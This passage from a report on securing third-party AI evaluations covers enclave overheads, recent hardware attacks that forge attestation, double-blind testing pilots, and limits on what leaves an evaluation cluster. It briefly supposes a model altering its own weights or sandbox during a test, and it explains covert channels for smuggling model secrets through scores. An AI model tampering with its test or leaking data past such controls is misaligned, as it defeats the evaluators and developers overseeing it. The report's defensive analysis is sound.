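where a step produces the next token for every conversation the GPU is handling. With one widely used program, the CPU sent about 185 commands per step. That added some 2.2 milliseconds to a step that normally took 4.5. In a simplified test, recording all the commands once and replaying them as a single unit cut the slowdown from a factor of 2.41 to 1.04.

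The 34 to 39 per cent loss has another cause. The software normally copies each finished token back to the CPU while the GPU starts on the next one, but confidential mode makes the GPU wait until the copy finishes. Modified software avoids this wait.

Evaluators should probably not count on the 1 per cent figure. It depends on software tuned to do one fixed job. An evaluator who stops the model after each layer to copy its activations interrupts the sequence of commands that the tuning relies on. Swapping models is also slow, because every set of weights must be encrypted on its way to the GPU. In one of Asad and Grunseid's tests, data reached the GPU at 3.5 gigabytes a second, compared with 51.6 normally. The delay matters little if a model stays loaded for days, but more if an evaluator wants to compare ten checkpoints on one machine.

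Even so, the delay is bearable, and developers and evaluators will need a better reason than speed to reject enclaves. The 11-hour question set discussed earlier would take about 13 and a half hours with a 17.5 per cent loss, and about 18 hours with a 39 per cent loss.

### What an enclave leaves open

An enclave protects whatever program runs in it, including a malicious one. If the evaluation software contains a hidden instruction to copy out the questions, the chip will still encrypt the program's memory and sign an accurate fingerprint of its code. Ordinary programming errors also remain, and if an attacker exploits one after startup, the fingerprint taken earlier will not change. Attestation therefore leaves it to the people who read the code to establish trust, and they have to decide before the test what each side's program may do. This is difficult when the developer wants to keep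 the inference code secret as well as the weights.

Encryption also doesn't control what the program is written to send out. An evaluator could write a scoring script that hides parts of the weights in the decimal places of its results. A model's answers can reveal a lot about the model, as distillation shows, and a detailed score for every question can reveal something about the questions. The enclave therefore needs egress rules, like any other part of the cluster.

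The report also leaves out the weights, because the developer sends them in after startup. A trustworthy program inside the enclave can compute a fingerprint of the weights and include it in the 64 free bytes of a later report. Two evaluators could then confirm that they had tested the same weights, but not that the developer uses those weights to serve customers.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead state that AMD's design does not guarantee availability, so the host can still shut the enclave down. A host that can't read the results could stop a test it expects to go badly, and the evaluator would have only the interruption as evidence.

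### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have broken the protections in all three chipmakers' products in the past two years. The attacks differ most in the access they need, from software control of the host to a device plugged into the machine.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) attacked the memory with an interposer, a small device that sits between a memory module and its socket and records the encrypted traffic. They built it with tweezers and a simple soldering iron from second-hand parts costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The attacker also needs control of the host's operating system.

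The recordings are useful because, on current server chips, the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext for as long as the key stays the same. An attacker who can't decrypt anything can still recognise when a value repeats and, by watching a known calculation, work out which value it was. Intel's older enclaves for personal computers did not have this weakness, but they could protect only 512 megabytes of memory, and Intel gave up some protection to raise that limit to a terabyte.

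On a fully updated Intel machine, the team extracted the key used to authenticate the machine's attestation reports. They could then sign reports for enclaves that did not exist. They also ran GPU work without protection and passed Nvidia's check by presenting a genuine report from a GPU in another computer. On AMD's latest generation, they recovered secret keys from a program running inside an enclave.

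Another device, Battering RAM, makes two memory addresses lead to the same place in memory, so an attacker can reach an enclave's data through the second address. Intel's *More information encrypted memory frameworks* acknowledges that this lets the attacker freely read and write memory protected by SGX, Intel's older enclave design.

Vendors mainly respond that they never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope, and SecurityWeek reported that AMD took the same position on Battering RAM. A software update would not stop these attacks, because the remedy, according to *TEE Anchor* (2026), is a change to the encryption hardware inside the processor, which requires new chips. AMD has nevertheless fixed some physical attacks that it considers out of scope. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* lists December 2025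 firmware that fixes one of them, and a flag in the platform information shows whether the fix is in place.

Attacks that need no screwdriver are more awkward for the vendors, because a hostile hypervisor is exactly what they claim to protect against. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the root secret from AMD's Milan processors, the first generation with SEV-SNP, using only software. Their attack undermines the rule that a chip can't lie about its firmware version. In simplified form, the chip starts from a root secret *s*₂₅₅ and hashes it repeatedly:

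*s*ᵢ₋₁ = H(*s*ᵢ)

Firmware version *v* gets a signing key based on a secret, *s*ᵥ. Someone who breaks version 10 can hash its secret to get the one for version 9, but can't calculate the secret for version 11, because nobody can run a hash function in reverse. The scheme fails if the root secret leaks, since every other secret follows from it. Shen and Qin loaded old, faulty firmware and used it to recover the root secret, which let them sign reports for any version, including the newest.

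AMD replied in *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* that the first step of the attack exploits known flaws and is impossible on firmware issued since 2021. It told the researchers that the second step needed no action because it depends on the first. This reasoning holds for an outside attacker, but a hostile host can reinstall the old firmware, extract the secret, and then claim to be up to date. The safe course for an evaluator is to refuse all Milan processors, which is possible because AMD's certificates identify the processor family.

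AMD has also acknowledged that a host administrator could interfere with enclaves on some of its newer chips. It has released or planned fixes, according to its *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*.

Side-channel attacks can exploit the parts of the processor that an enclave shares with the host, such as its caches, without breaking the encryption. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to researchers who say that a malicious cloud host can infer sensitive data from TDX enclaves this way. Intel says that programmers can prevent this by following its guidelines inside the enclave. In an evaluation, whoever writes the inference software is responsible for following those guidelines. The tokenizer, which converts text into tokens, needs particular care because it looks up words in a table, and the pattern of lookups depends on the words in the prompt.

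### When the host is a suspect

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead write that customers usually distrust the cloud company as the operator of the hypervisor but trust the same company not to tamper with the hardware. This is reasonable for a bank that rents servers, because a large data centre has guards and the cloud company has little to gain from the bank's data. *TEE Anchor* also considers guarded data centres more resistant to tampering. In an evaluation, however, the host may be one of the two parties that the enclave is supposed to protect from each other.

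If the developer hosts the test, it has physical access to the hardware and an interest in both the questions and the score. With a stolen attestation key, it could read the questions and substitute a safer model while still passing all the evaluator's checks. The enclave would still be worth having because it prevents accidental leaks of the questions. To read them, someone at the company would have to attack the hardware deliberately, which is much harder to excuse than a badly configured log.

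The evaluator's own premises are a worse place for an enclave, because someone there could steal the model itself. A staff member with $1,000, some skill and a few undisturbed nights would be a serious threat. On current chips, a developer would be right to refuse unless the evaluator's machine room were as well protected as a well-guarded data centre. A cloud company with no stake in the result best fits the vendors' assumptions, but the weights are valuable enough that its employees might be tempted or bribed to steal them.

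Guards at the data centre can't prevent an attack that happens elsewhere. Chuang and colleagues could use a key extracted from one machine to sign forged reports on any other. An attacker could buy a server, extract its key at home, and then make an unprotected machine look like an enclave. Some blockchain services are responding by checking where a machine is, or by listing individual processors that they know to be in secure buildings. Evaluators could keep such a list too, but they would have to insist on reports that identify the chip, since AMD also offers cloud companies a type of certificate that omits the chip's identity.

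A list of approved chips does not protect against physical attacks by the owner of the building. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) argues that enclave designs should take such attacks into account, but the chips now in data centres will be there for years. Until they are replaced, the missing assurance has to come from inspection and physical security. The evaluator could inspect the machine, seal its case and keep a camera on it, or both sides could agree on a site that neither controls.

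### Cryptography without trusted chips

Two mathematical methods avoid the need to trust a chipmaker. In the first, secure multi-party computation, the developer and the evaluator each keep their secret on their own machines, exchange numbers that look random, and learn only the final result. Rajore and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. Each question took 12.27 seconds, about 230 times as long as on an ordinary GPU, and required the two sides to exchange almost 39 gigabytes of data. Their full set of 5,153 questions would take 17 and a half hours. Newer methods need less communication, but frontier models are far larger. The system they tested also assumes that both sides follow the procedure honestly and know the model's architecture, which developers of closed models often keep secret. In the second method, a zero-knowledge proof, the developer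 runs the model and proves that the answer came from weights with a particular fingerprint, without showing the weights. This could expose a swapped model even if the developer owned every machine involved, but the developer would still see the questions, and computing the proof takes far longer than running the model. Despite its faults, an enclave in a guarded building is currently more practical for a private test of a frontier model.

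## Hiding the test from the developer and the model from the evaluator

Even when an enclave is available, the developer and the evaluator have to settle what each may keep from the other. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, describe the conflict with sets. Let *P*ₘ be what the model's owner wants to keep private and *R*ₑ what the evaluator needs from the owner. *P*ₑ and *R*ₘ are the same with the roles exchanged. The two sides have a mutual privacy problem if

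*P*ₘ ∩ *R*ₑ ≠ ∅ and *P*ₑ ∩ *R*ₘ ≠ ∅

or in words, if each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

A developer has little use for the evaluator's questions, but it wants assurance that the evaluator keeps to the agreed limits. The simplest way to get that assurance is to watch the evaluator at work, which reveals the questions. Double-blind evaluation relies on the possibility that the developer could get the same assurance by approving the evaluator's code beforehand, which would remove most of the conflict.

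### What contamination does to a score

Benchmark contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions. Suppose a model could answer 60 per cent of a 1,000-question benchmark without having seen it, but has memorised the answers to 100 randomly chosen questions. It will score about 64 per cent and beat a better model that scores 62 per cent without contamination.

Outsiders can rarely measure contamination in closed models because they can't search the training data. The earlier figure, leaks in roughly half of 31 models, is weak evidence about other kinds of test. MINT Research's news digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) notes that the underlying study's abstract covers only mathematical reasoning and doesn't give that fraction, so the figure is Trask and colleagues' interpretation of the study.

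Some evaluators already withhold questions from developers. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles. When the benchmark's creators tested OpenAI's o3, they used only their "semi-private" questions and did not submit the fully private ones to OpenAI's interface.

Governments want unseen tests too. Scale AI, a data company, worked with the American government's testing centre CAISI (now CAISSI) to write DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale's Max Fenkell explained that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale has tested roughly 30 frontier models on DualChem. If it tested closed models through ordinary interfaces, their developers have received the questions.

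Evaluators may also want to hide how they score the answers. A developer who knows that an evaluator will judge a filter by the share of dangerous prompts it catches can make the filter block almost everything. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that detected emissions tests from signs such as steering wheel position. Volkswagen could do this because it knew the test procedure in detail.

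An AI developer can cheat without such software because it usually knows when a test is taking place. It could submit an unusually cautious model even if it didn't know any of the questions.

A developer can also test many versions and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues mention a company, which MINT Research identifies as Meta, that tried 27 private versions on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on users' votes. If 27 equally good models take a test whose scores have a standard error of one point, the best score will on average be about two points too high. Hiding the questions doesn't prevent this, so the developer would have to disclose how many versions it tested.

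### The case for letting the developer look

Bucknall and colleagues discuss the objection that nobody can judge the quality of a secret test. They find it compelling, and suggest that an official body could accredit evaluators and that tests in less sensitive fields could be more open.

The other objection is that a developer who knows the evaluators' method can help them. After an early audit by the team that is now METR, Anthropic wrote that it could have helped the auditors find more worrying behaviour if it had known their approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could instead give evaluators more access and information. Evaluators would then waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but would keep their independence.

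This works for knowledge that a developer can write down in advance. It works less well for problems, such as prompts in an unsuitable format, that an engineer could diagnose only by watching a test go wrong. Evaluators could get some of that help by rehearsing with the developer on similar questions that they don't mind revealing.

### When both sides bring secret code

An enclave protects a user from the company that owns the computer. In a double-blind test, two users also need protection from each other. Trask and colleagues start with the millionaires' problem, a classic puzzle in cryptography in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. One of them starts an enclave with a short open-source program that accepts two numbers, outputs who has more, deletes everything and shuts down. Both read the program, check through attestation that the enclave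 is running it, and send in their bank balances.

The solution works because both millionaires can read the whole program. In an evaluation, parts of the program are secret, because the code that runs the model reveals how the developer built it, and the scoring code may reveal the evaluator's method. But an evaluator who can't read the developer's code can't rule out that it sends the test questions to the developer.

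Trask and colleagues address this by checking which functions the hidden code calls. Even a secret model is built largely from ordinary functions, such as adding two tables of numbers, that anyone can look up in open-source libraries like PyTorch. A function that starts a server can send data over a network, but one that adds numbers can't. The developer and evaluator therefore agree on an allow-list of functions that can't send data out. The developer may redact any part of its code that calls only functions on the list. A program called syft-restrict checks this when the developer submits the code, and the evaluator sees the redacted version with confirmation that it passed. An evaluator with secret scoring code can redact it in the same way.

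The check shows that hidden code can't send data out, but not that it does the right calculation. A developer could use only permitted arithmetic and still run a different model or make the real one refuse more often. The list doesn't fully protect the developer either. Trask and colleagues want the evaluator's list to exclude functions that leak the developer's secrets, but a combination of individually harmless functions can still hide pieces of the weights in a score. The two sides therefore also need to limit the size and format of the results.

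### From mock model to shutdown

The procedure uses PySyft, free software for working with data that its owner doesn't want to hand over. It comes from OpenMined, a non-profit organisation, and has seven steps:

1. The developer gathers the weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator gathers the questions and any scoring code.
2. One side starts an enclave with PySyft installed and pays for it. This side can switch the enclave off but has no other special powers.
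3. Each side requests an attestation report and checks it.
4. If their programs have to fit together closely, each side uploads a mock version of its model or test. A mock model accepts the same kind of input as the real one and returns the same kind of output, so the evaluator can write and debug code without touching the real model. Two sides that use a standard interface can skip this step.
5. Both sides upload the real model, the real questions and their code, with any redactions. The enclave doesn't run the code yet.
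6. Each side reads the other's redacted code and the result of the allow-list check, then approves or rejects it.
7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whoever the two sides agreed should have them. It then shuts down.

Trask and colleagues suggest that each side could run its software in a service such as Google Colab, which executes code on Google's servers. In the third step, the evaluator's questions would be readable on those servers before encryption, so anyone testing a Google model should run the software on their own computer.

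The sixth step lets the developer block a test it dislikes. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, note that in every OpenMined deployment up to that point, owners could refuse any research question, and they want legislation as a backstop. Keeping the test secret gives the evaluator some protection, because the developer can't object to particular questions it has never seen.

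### A rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined tried an early version in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that neither side risked a real secret. The test used GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, in place of Anthropic's closed models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public biology dataset, in place of AISI's confidential questions. Each organisation kept its material on its own servers until the test. The enclave ran on an H100 in Microsoft's Azure cloud.

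Beers and Toner write that the evaluation took under two hours once the model and the data were in the enclave. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues give a more precise and much shorter time of 28 minutes and 3 seconds for writing the test code together, approving it and running it. Transferring the files, running the test and delivering the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of this, or about 4 per cent. But everyone whose approval was needed was on the same call, which will be rare in a real evaluation.

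The trial did not hide everything that a real test would need to hide. The researcher who ran it could see the model's full architecture, and Anthropic could read the evaluation code. Bucknall and colleagues consider the visible architecture a significant limitation and note that the trial covered only benchmarking. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the trial did not reach the central milestone of protecting two organisations' real secrets.

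Beers and Toner were more optimistic. They wrote that the foundational research problems had been solved and that larger models would mainly require engineering. That was premature, because OpenMined's own report on the trial still listed research problems, such as secrets leaking through the timing of messages between GPUs. Beers and Toner work at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which OpenMined thanks for early funding and support of PySyft.

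### Gemini on one GPU

The first test with real secrets on both sides took place in the summer of 2026. Google DeepMind supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which Google had introduced as the fastest and cheapest model of its family. Epoch AI's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (Jun 2025)* lists a preview from June 2025, so the model was about a year old. Trask and colleagues call it "frontier-class", which is generous for a small model of that age, but its weights were secret.

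The model ran on a single H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory in Google's cloud, next to an Intel processor with TDX. Google streamed the weights into the enclave at startup, and its own serving software then ran the model there.

Two organisations tested it. AVERI used prompts from the reserve set of MLCommons's AILuminate benchmark, including some on hate speech and violent crime. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used a private set designed to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore's context.

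In the general design, only overall figures leave the enclave. In AVERI's run, the model's full answers left the enclave encrypted, and AVERI's staff decrypted and graded them. Google lost little by this, since any customer can collect Gemini's answers. But because people graded the answers afterwards, the run barely tested whether an evaluator can hide scoring code inside the enclave.

AVERI gave Google a confidential report with its observations and a few figures. An evaluator has to write such a report carefully, because a precise description of a failure can reveal the question that caused it. According to MINT Research, AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind.

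The technical paper doesn't report safety scores, the number of prompts, the running time or any slowdown measured in the pilot. The pilot is good evidence that a large developer and two outside organisations will entrust real secrets to such a system, but it provides no evidence about how safe Gemini is and very little about how fast or reliable the method is.

### Whom the evaluators still had to trust

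In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Google DeepMind's announcement of the pilot, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts." Trask and colleagues' technical paper supports a weaker claim, that an enclave keeps a user safe as long as the cloud company and the chipmaker don't conspire. In the pilot, the cloud company, Google, also owned the model, so the evaluators were hiding their prompts from the company that ran the machine.

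Google's code for running the model was a further difficulty. Rewriting it to use only open-source functions would have taken too much engineering work, so some proprietary code remained, and "not all code could be inspected or allowlisted". This code was part of the software that processed the questions in readable form. The evaluators could not verify that it was unable to send data out, so they had to rely on Google or on whatever limits the rest of the system imposed.

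The evaluators also depended on Google to tell them what software the enclave was running. Outsiders could not reproduce its operating system because building it requires Google's private signing keys, and Google itself verified the attestation report. In principle, Google could therefore have approved an enclave running different software, without any help from Intel.

Both sides had secrets in the enclave. The evaluators depended on Google's good conduct to protect theirs, but Google hardly had to trust the evaluators, because the weights stayed in its own cloud, under its own software, and AVERI received only the answers.

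OpenMined is not entirely separate from Google either. The paper's first author, Andrew Trask, lists both as affiliations, and Google funded PySyft early on. PySyft's code is open for anyone to inspect, which reduces the concern if someone independent inspects it.

Trask and colleagues reply that AVERI knew about the proprietary code and accepted the arrangement. They also point out that the operating system's source code is open, that Google publishes the expected fingerprints, and that an outside party has validated the build process. They promise to revisit the weaknesses in future work.

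These safeguards make accidental leaks, one of the paper's main concerns, much less likely. There is no sign that anyone at Google tampered with the system to read the questions. But for an evaluator who fears deliberate cheating, the announcement should have said that Google could see the prompts only by deceiving the evaluators.

Dividing the roles differently would help. In the 2024 trial, neither side owned the cloud, and services run by Microsoft and Nvidia checked the attestation. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues note that anyone could run such a service, so an evaluator could run one itself or choose an organisation it trusts. Running Gemini on another company's cloud would mean sending the weights to a possible competitor of Google. The hidden code would remain a problem on any cloud until Google rewrote it or let a trusted reviewer read it.

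Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain a model that interferes with its own test. If the model changed its weights or its sandbox, they write, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop at once. An ordinary attestation report can't detect such a change, because it records only the software the enclave started with. The system would have to keep measuring itself during the test, and something the model couldn't alter would have to stop the machine if the fingerprint changed.

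### Contracts and code review

Trask and colleagues found that the main bottleneck had shifted from hardware to the human work of negotiating legal agreements and reviewing code. They give no hours or costs for 2026. Human work also took up most of the 2024 trial, in which people spent nearly 27 of the 28 minutes preparing and approving a test on five rows of public data.

The finding is plausible for a small model on one GPU, but it doesn't quite fit the paper's account of the pilot. The largest gap in the evaluators' protection was the code they could not inspect, and it remained because of the engineering work needed to close it. A developer that expected many outside tests could do that work once for each family of models and spread the cost over those tests.

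Repeat evaluations should also require less legal work and review. Once two organisations have signed a contract and approved a program, they can reuse both for another set of questions, as long as the program stays the same. A new method needs new code, which the developer has to review from the beginning.

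## Studying a model's internals without taking them away

The double-blind tests run so far examined a model's answers. An evaluator who suspects that a model recognises tests will also want its activations, which developers are much more reluctant to release. In 2024 Apollo Research mentioned that privacy-preserving technology might let evaluators run algorithms on a model's internals without being able to copy them. With this arrangement, usually called de facto white-box access, the evaluator can use white-box methods without the weights being moved.

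In TrojAI, an American research programme, outside teams have already had their code run on models they had not seen. They wrote programs that inspect a model for backdoors and sent them to NIST, the US standards institute, which ran them. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes how results left the virtual machine where each program ran. The machine could not open any outgoing connection during the job. When the job ended, the host copied the results to its own storage and released the machine. NIST did not check the submitted software, but each team had to name a contact at its institution whom NIST could call about unusual activity. That was reasonable for models made for the programme, since their theft would have done little harm beyond spoiling a test, but a developer would want stricter rules for a frontier model.

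### Hooks, probes and steering on request

Britain's AISI has published a free tool, *vLLM-Lens*, for reading and changing activations while a model runs. It plugs into vLLM, a popular program that combines the tokens of several users' requests into one batch and passes them through the model together. The tool attaches hooks, short pieces of code that run as each layer finishes. It uses vLLM's records to identify which part of the batch belongs to each request, so it can copy the activations of one request and steer another in the same pass. It returns the copied activations with the model's answer.

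The tool works on large models. AISI used it to run three lie-detection probes on 371 samples from Kimi-K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters, in under four and a half minutes. But the tool can access only the residual stream, the running total that each layer reads and adds to. *vLLM Hook v0* (Ko and Chen, 2026) describes a plug-in from IBM that can also read attention patterns, which show how strongly the model links one token to another, and use them to detect adversarial prompts.

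AISI's tool gives the raw activations to whoever requested them, which is fine for open models. A cluster that holds a closed model would have to keep the activations inside and let the evaluator analyze them there. To train a linear probe to detect lies, for example, the evaluator sends in labelled transcripts, and a program inside the cluster adjusts the probe's weights until lies score high and honest answers score low. The evaluator then tests the probe on other transcripts, and only the error rates have to leave the cluster. Other methods can work the same way.

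| Method | What the evaluator sends in | What stays inside | What can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled transcripts; choice of layer | Activations; the probe | Error rates |
| Steering | Two contrasting sets of prompts; a strength | The steering direction | How often the behaviour changed |
| Expert routing (which parts of the model handle each token) | Sets of prompts to compare | The routing record | Differences between the sets |
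| Input gradients | A prompt and an answer of interest | The gradients | Which words influenced the answer most |
| Fine-tuning | Training data; settings | The altered model | Scores before and after |

Some fine-tuning methods save computing resources by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra weights, called an adapter. A 16,384-by-16,384 table of weights contains 268 million numbers, while a typical small adapter for it might have 262,000. The adapter should stay inside the cluster too, because its dimensions reveal those of the table.

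This research is harder to secure than a fixed benchmark because evaluators write new code after seeing their first results, while an attestation report covers only the software present when the machine was measured. *INTCC* (2026), a general design for interactive confidential computing, splits the system in two. The researcher writes Python in one part, handling only proxies that stand in for the real objects. The other part, which is measured, holds the secret data and does the calculations. The system tracks the sensitivity of all data and treats any number computed from a secret as secret too. Such a number can leave only through a "declassification function" that both sides have approved. In an evaluation, this function might return the average of at least 500 scores, rounded to two decimal places. The evaluator could then write new analysis code every hour without waiting for a new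 review, provided the results left through the same few functions.

### The ICML design and a partial build

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, combines these elements in one architecture with three parts. An enclave holds the model. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives evaluators signals from inside the model without revealing the weights. A governed exit limits how much anyone could extract through the results. The interface is meant to be a standard, so an evaluator could write a test once and run it on several companies' models.

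The paper sets out a formal threat model, which states what an attacker is assumed to be able to do, and analyses the remaining risks. It also describes three ways to deploy the system that divide trust differently, so that more developers might agree to take part. It calls the enclave layer "production-ready", but the instrumentation layer is a design that still needs to be built and tested, and the paper recommends a small pilot facility. Its security claims therefore rest on analysis and not on a running system. The claim about enclaves also needs a caveat for the largest models, because Trask and colleagues ran their pilot on one GPU and leave clusters of many protected machines to future work.

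Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has taken a similar design further. It ran GLM-5.1, an open model with about 744 billion parameters, in an enclave with AISI's hooks attached. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026), in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, report that Pour Demain also demonstrated access controls and a governance layer. Both work for Tinfoil, whose enclave service hosted the test, and the test did not involve secret weights.

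They report that confidential mode causes a slowdown of 33 to 38 per cent with the hooks attached, but their table gives 33.4 per cent for GLM-5.1 and 38.3 per cent for another, unnamed model. Both figures understate the total slowdown for the evaluator. The hooks don't work when the GPU replays a recorded sequence of commands, so the software has to send each command separately. For the unnamed model, this raised the time from 0.445 to 1.589 seconds before any encryption. With the hooks and the enclave, it took 2.168 seconds, nearly five times as long as ordinary software on an ordinary machine. With the same slowdown, the 11-hour question set from earlier would take more than two days.

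AISI found a much smaller slowdown, about 20 per cent, when it compared its tool with plain vLLM on a 30-billion-parameter model without an enclave. AISI generated 1,000 completions in large batches, which probably gave the GPU more work per command. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that the software could keep using recorded commands for every layer that has no hook, though nobody has done this yet. An evaluator with 20 business days could tolerate a fivefold slowdown on a test of a few thousand transcripts.

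*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) is an earlier paper that is more concerned with procedure. Its co-author Alejandro Tlaie also worked on the Pour Demain design. The paper recommends graded levels of access, including de facto white-box access through a controlled interface, along with logs, bandwidth limits, protection against outputs that reveal too much, and rules on evaluators' conflicts of interest. It favours testing on the developer's premises, which makes it easier to stop someone from taking a file but gives control of the machines back to the developer. The ICML paper's different deployments are meant to offer other ways of dividing that control. The two papers complement each other fairly well, because an exit filter can enforce a bandwidth limit but can't detect whether a competitor is paying the evaluator.

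### Ten megabytes a day

Suppose 10 megabytes of data can leave the cluster each day, or about 116 bytes a second, and the model has a trillion weights at one byte each. If each layer produces 16,384 activations per token, at two bytes each, one layer's activations take up about 33 kilobytes per token.

| What leaves | Size | Time or number at 10 MB a day |
|---|---|---|
| All the weights | 1 TB | 100,000 days, or about 274 years |
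| One layer's activations for 3,000 transcripts of 1,000 tokens | 98 GB | 27 years |
| One layer's activations for a single such transcript | 33 MB | A little over 3 days |
| 1,000 chains of thought of 5,000 tokens, as text | 20 MB | 2 days |
| A finished linear probe | 33 KB | About 300 a day |
| Scores for 3,000 transcripts, two bytes each | 6 KB | More than 1,600 sets a day |

The cap makes stealing the weights through the exit hopeless, but it also prevents evaluators from studying activations outside the cluster. The activations for about 300 tokens, less than a page of text, would use up the whole day's allowance. The analysis must therefore run inside the cluster, and the evaluator can take away only its conclusions. This is a real loss, because some discoveries begin when a researcher looks through data and notices something nobody planned to measure. The host can reduce this loss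 by letting the evaluator plot and search activations on a screen inside the cluster, but must then treat the screen as another exit.

The fourth row is the most worrying for a developer. A megabyte of text is far more valuable than a megabyte of activations, and a competitor could use a thousand full chains of thought to train another model. A limit of 10 megabytes a day is generous for distillation. A host might therefore want separate, lower limits for text that customers of the public product can't see.

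### Secrets that fit in two bytes

A developer's most valuable small secrets are facts about the model's design, such as the number and width of its layers. A cap measured in megabytes doesn't protect them, because a complete description of these numbers could fit in about a kilobyte. Researchers have already extracted one of these numbers through ordinary commercial interfaces.

The last step in a language model multiplies the final activations by a table of weights:

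*z* = *W* *h*

Here *h* contains *d* numbers, where *d* is the model's width, and *z* contains one logit for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than *d*, so the logits can't vary freely. Once an attacker has collected *d* independent sets of logits, every new set is a linear combination of those. The attacker can therefore find *d* by counting the independent sets, and can also use a standard calculation to recover *W*, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns.

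In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models, Ada and Babbage, for less than $20. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its whole last layer would cost under $2,000. OpenAI's interface showed log-probabilities only for the few most likely tokens, but customers could add a bias to any token's logit. The researchers used this bias to raise one token after another into the visible group until they had log-probabilities for every token.

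The researchers warned the companies before publishing, and both OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reports, which blocked the cheapest attack.

An evaluator with AL3 access gets all the logits and doesn't need the trick. A cap on exports would delay an attacker who wants to compute the width outside the cluster. For a width of 16,384, the attacker needs the logits of slightly more than 16,384 tokens for each of as many prompts. That is about 537 megabytes, which would take 54 days to export. But an evaluator whose code runs inside the cluster can compute the width there and export the answer in two bytes. The evaluator may not even need to compute it, because a linear probe has one weight per activation, so its length reveals the width.

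Developers can reduce such leaks by keeping probes inside the cluster and letting evaluators refer to them by a label. Trask and colleagues plan to explore "deferred execution frameworks that mask internal model architecture". With deferred execution, the evaluator writes instructions for objects they can't see, and the system later carries them out on the real ones. An evaluator could ask for "a layer two-thirds of the way through" without learning how many layers the model has.

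Many harmless-looking answers can also add up. A result that can take *N* different values carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information, so *k* results together carry at most

*L* = log₂ *N*₁ + log₂ *N*₂ + … + log₂ *N*ₖ

bits. A pass or fail carries one bit. An AUROC rounded to three decimal places has 1,001 possible values and carries about 10 bits, which is enough to encode the number of layers in any model with fewer than 1,000. Malicious code could therefore report the layer count disguised as a score. With 1,000 such scores a day for 20 days, it could smuggle out 25 kilobytes. At one byte per number, that is more than enough for a steering direction that suppresses the model's refusals, though the thief would also need a way to change the model's activations to use it.

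Rounding reduces the information in each result, and the host can keep a running total of *L*. The total has to cover everyone who tests the model, because an attacker with four accounts could otherwise collect a quarter of the secret through each. But *L* measures only how much information could leak, not whether it matters. Any limit loose enough for a useful report would also let someone leak the model's layer count, so somebody still has to review the results or the code that produces them.

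### How statistical offices check what leaves

Statistical offices and health services have long experience with the same difficulty. They hold records that researchers need, such as tax returns and hospital visits, but that nobody may carry away. Many let researchers work in a secure data centre, on records without names, and have staff check every table or graph before it leaves. A common way of organising this is the Five Safes, which began at Britain's Office for National Statistics in the early 2000s. It asks five questions, and each has a counterpart in an evaluation cluster:

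- **Safe projects:** is this an appropriate use of the data? A cluster would ask whether the test has a legitimate purpose.
- **Safe people:** can the centre trust the researchers to follow the rules? A cluster would vet its evaluators.
- **Safe settings:** does the facility prevent unauthorised use? Here the enclave and the isolated network do the work.
- **Safe data:** how much could the data themselves reveal? A data centre can remove names and addresses, but a host can't remove the secret from the weights and still have the same model.
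- **Safe outputs:** could the results identify anyone?

For the last question, checkers often start from simple rules, such as refusing any table cell that describes fewer than ten people. They also look for differencing. If one table counts 24 patients with a rare disease in a town and another counts 23 under the age of 90, both tables pass the rule, but subtracting one count from the other reveals a single patient aged 90 or over. Some centres let checkers depart from the rules when the context makes a result safe, which serves researchers better but requires staff with more skill.

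OpenSAFELY, a platform for research on English patients' medical records, comes closest to what an evaluation cluster would need. Researchers write their code using dummy data, and the platform runs that code on the real records, which the researchers never see. Two trained people check the results before release. The dummy data serve the same purpose as the mock model in the double-blind procedure.

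Several practices carry over well. Checkers can approve a type of result once, as *INTCC* does with its declassification functions. They can also compare each request with earlier releases, and a second checker catches some of the first one's mistakes. The Five Safes rely on five kinds of protection, so the others can make up for a weakness in one, such as the lack of "safe data".

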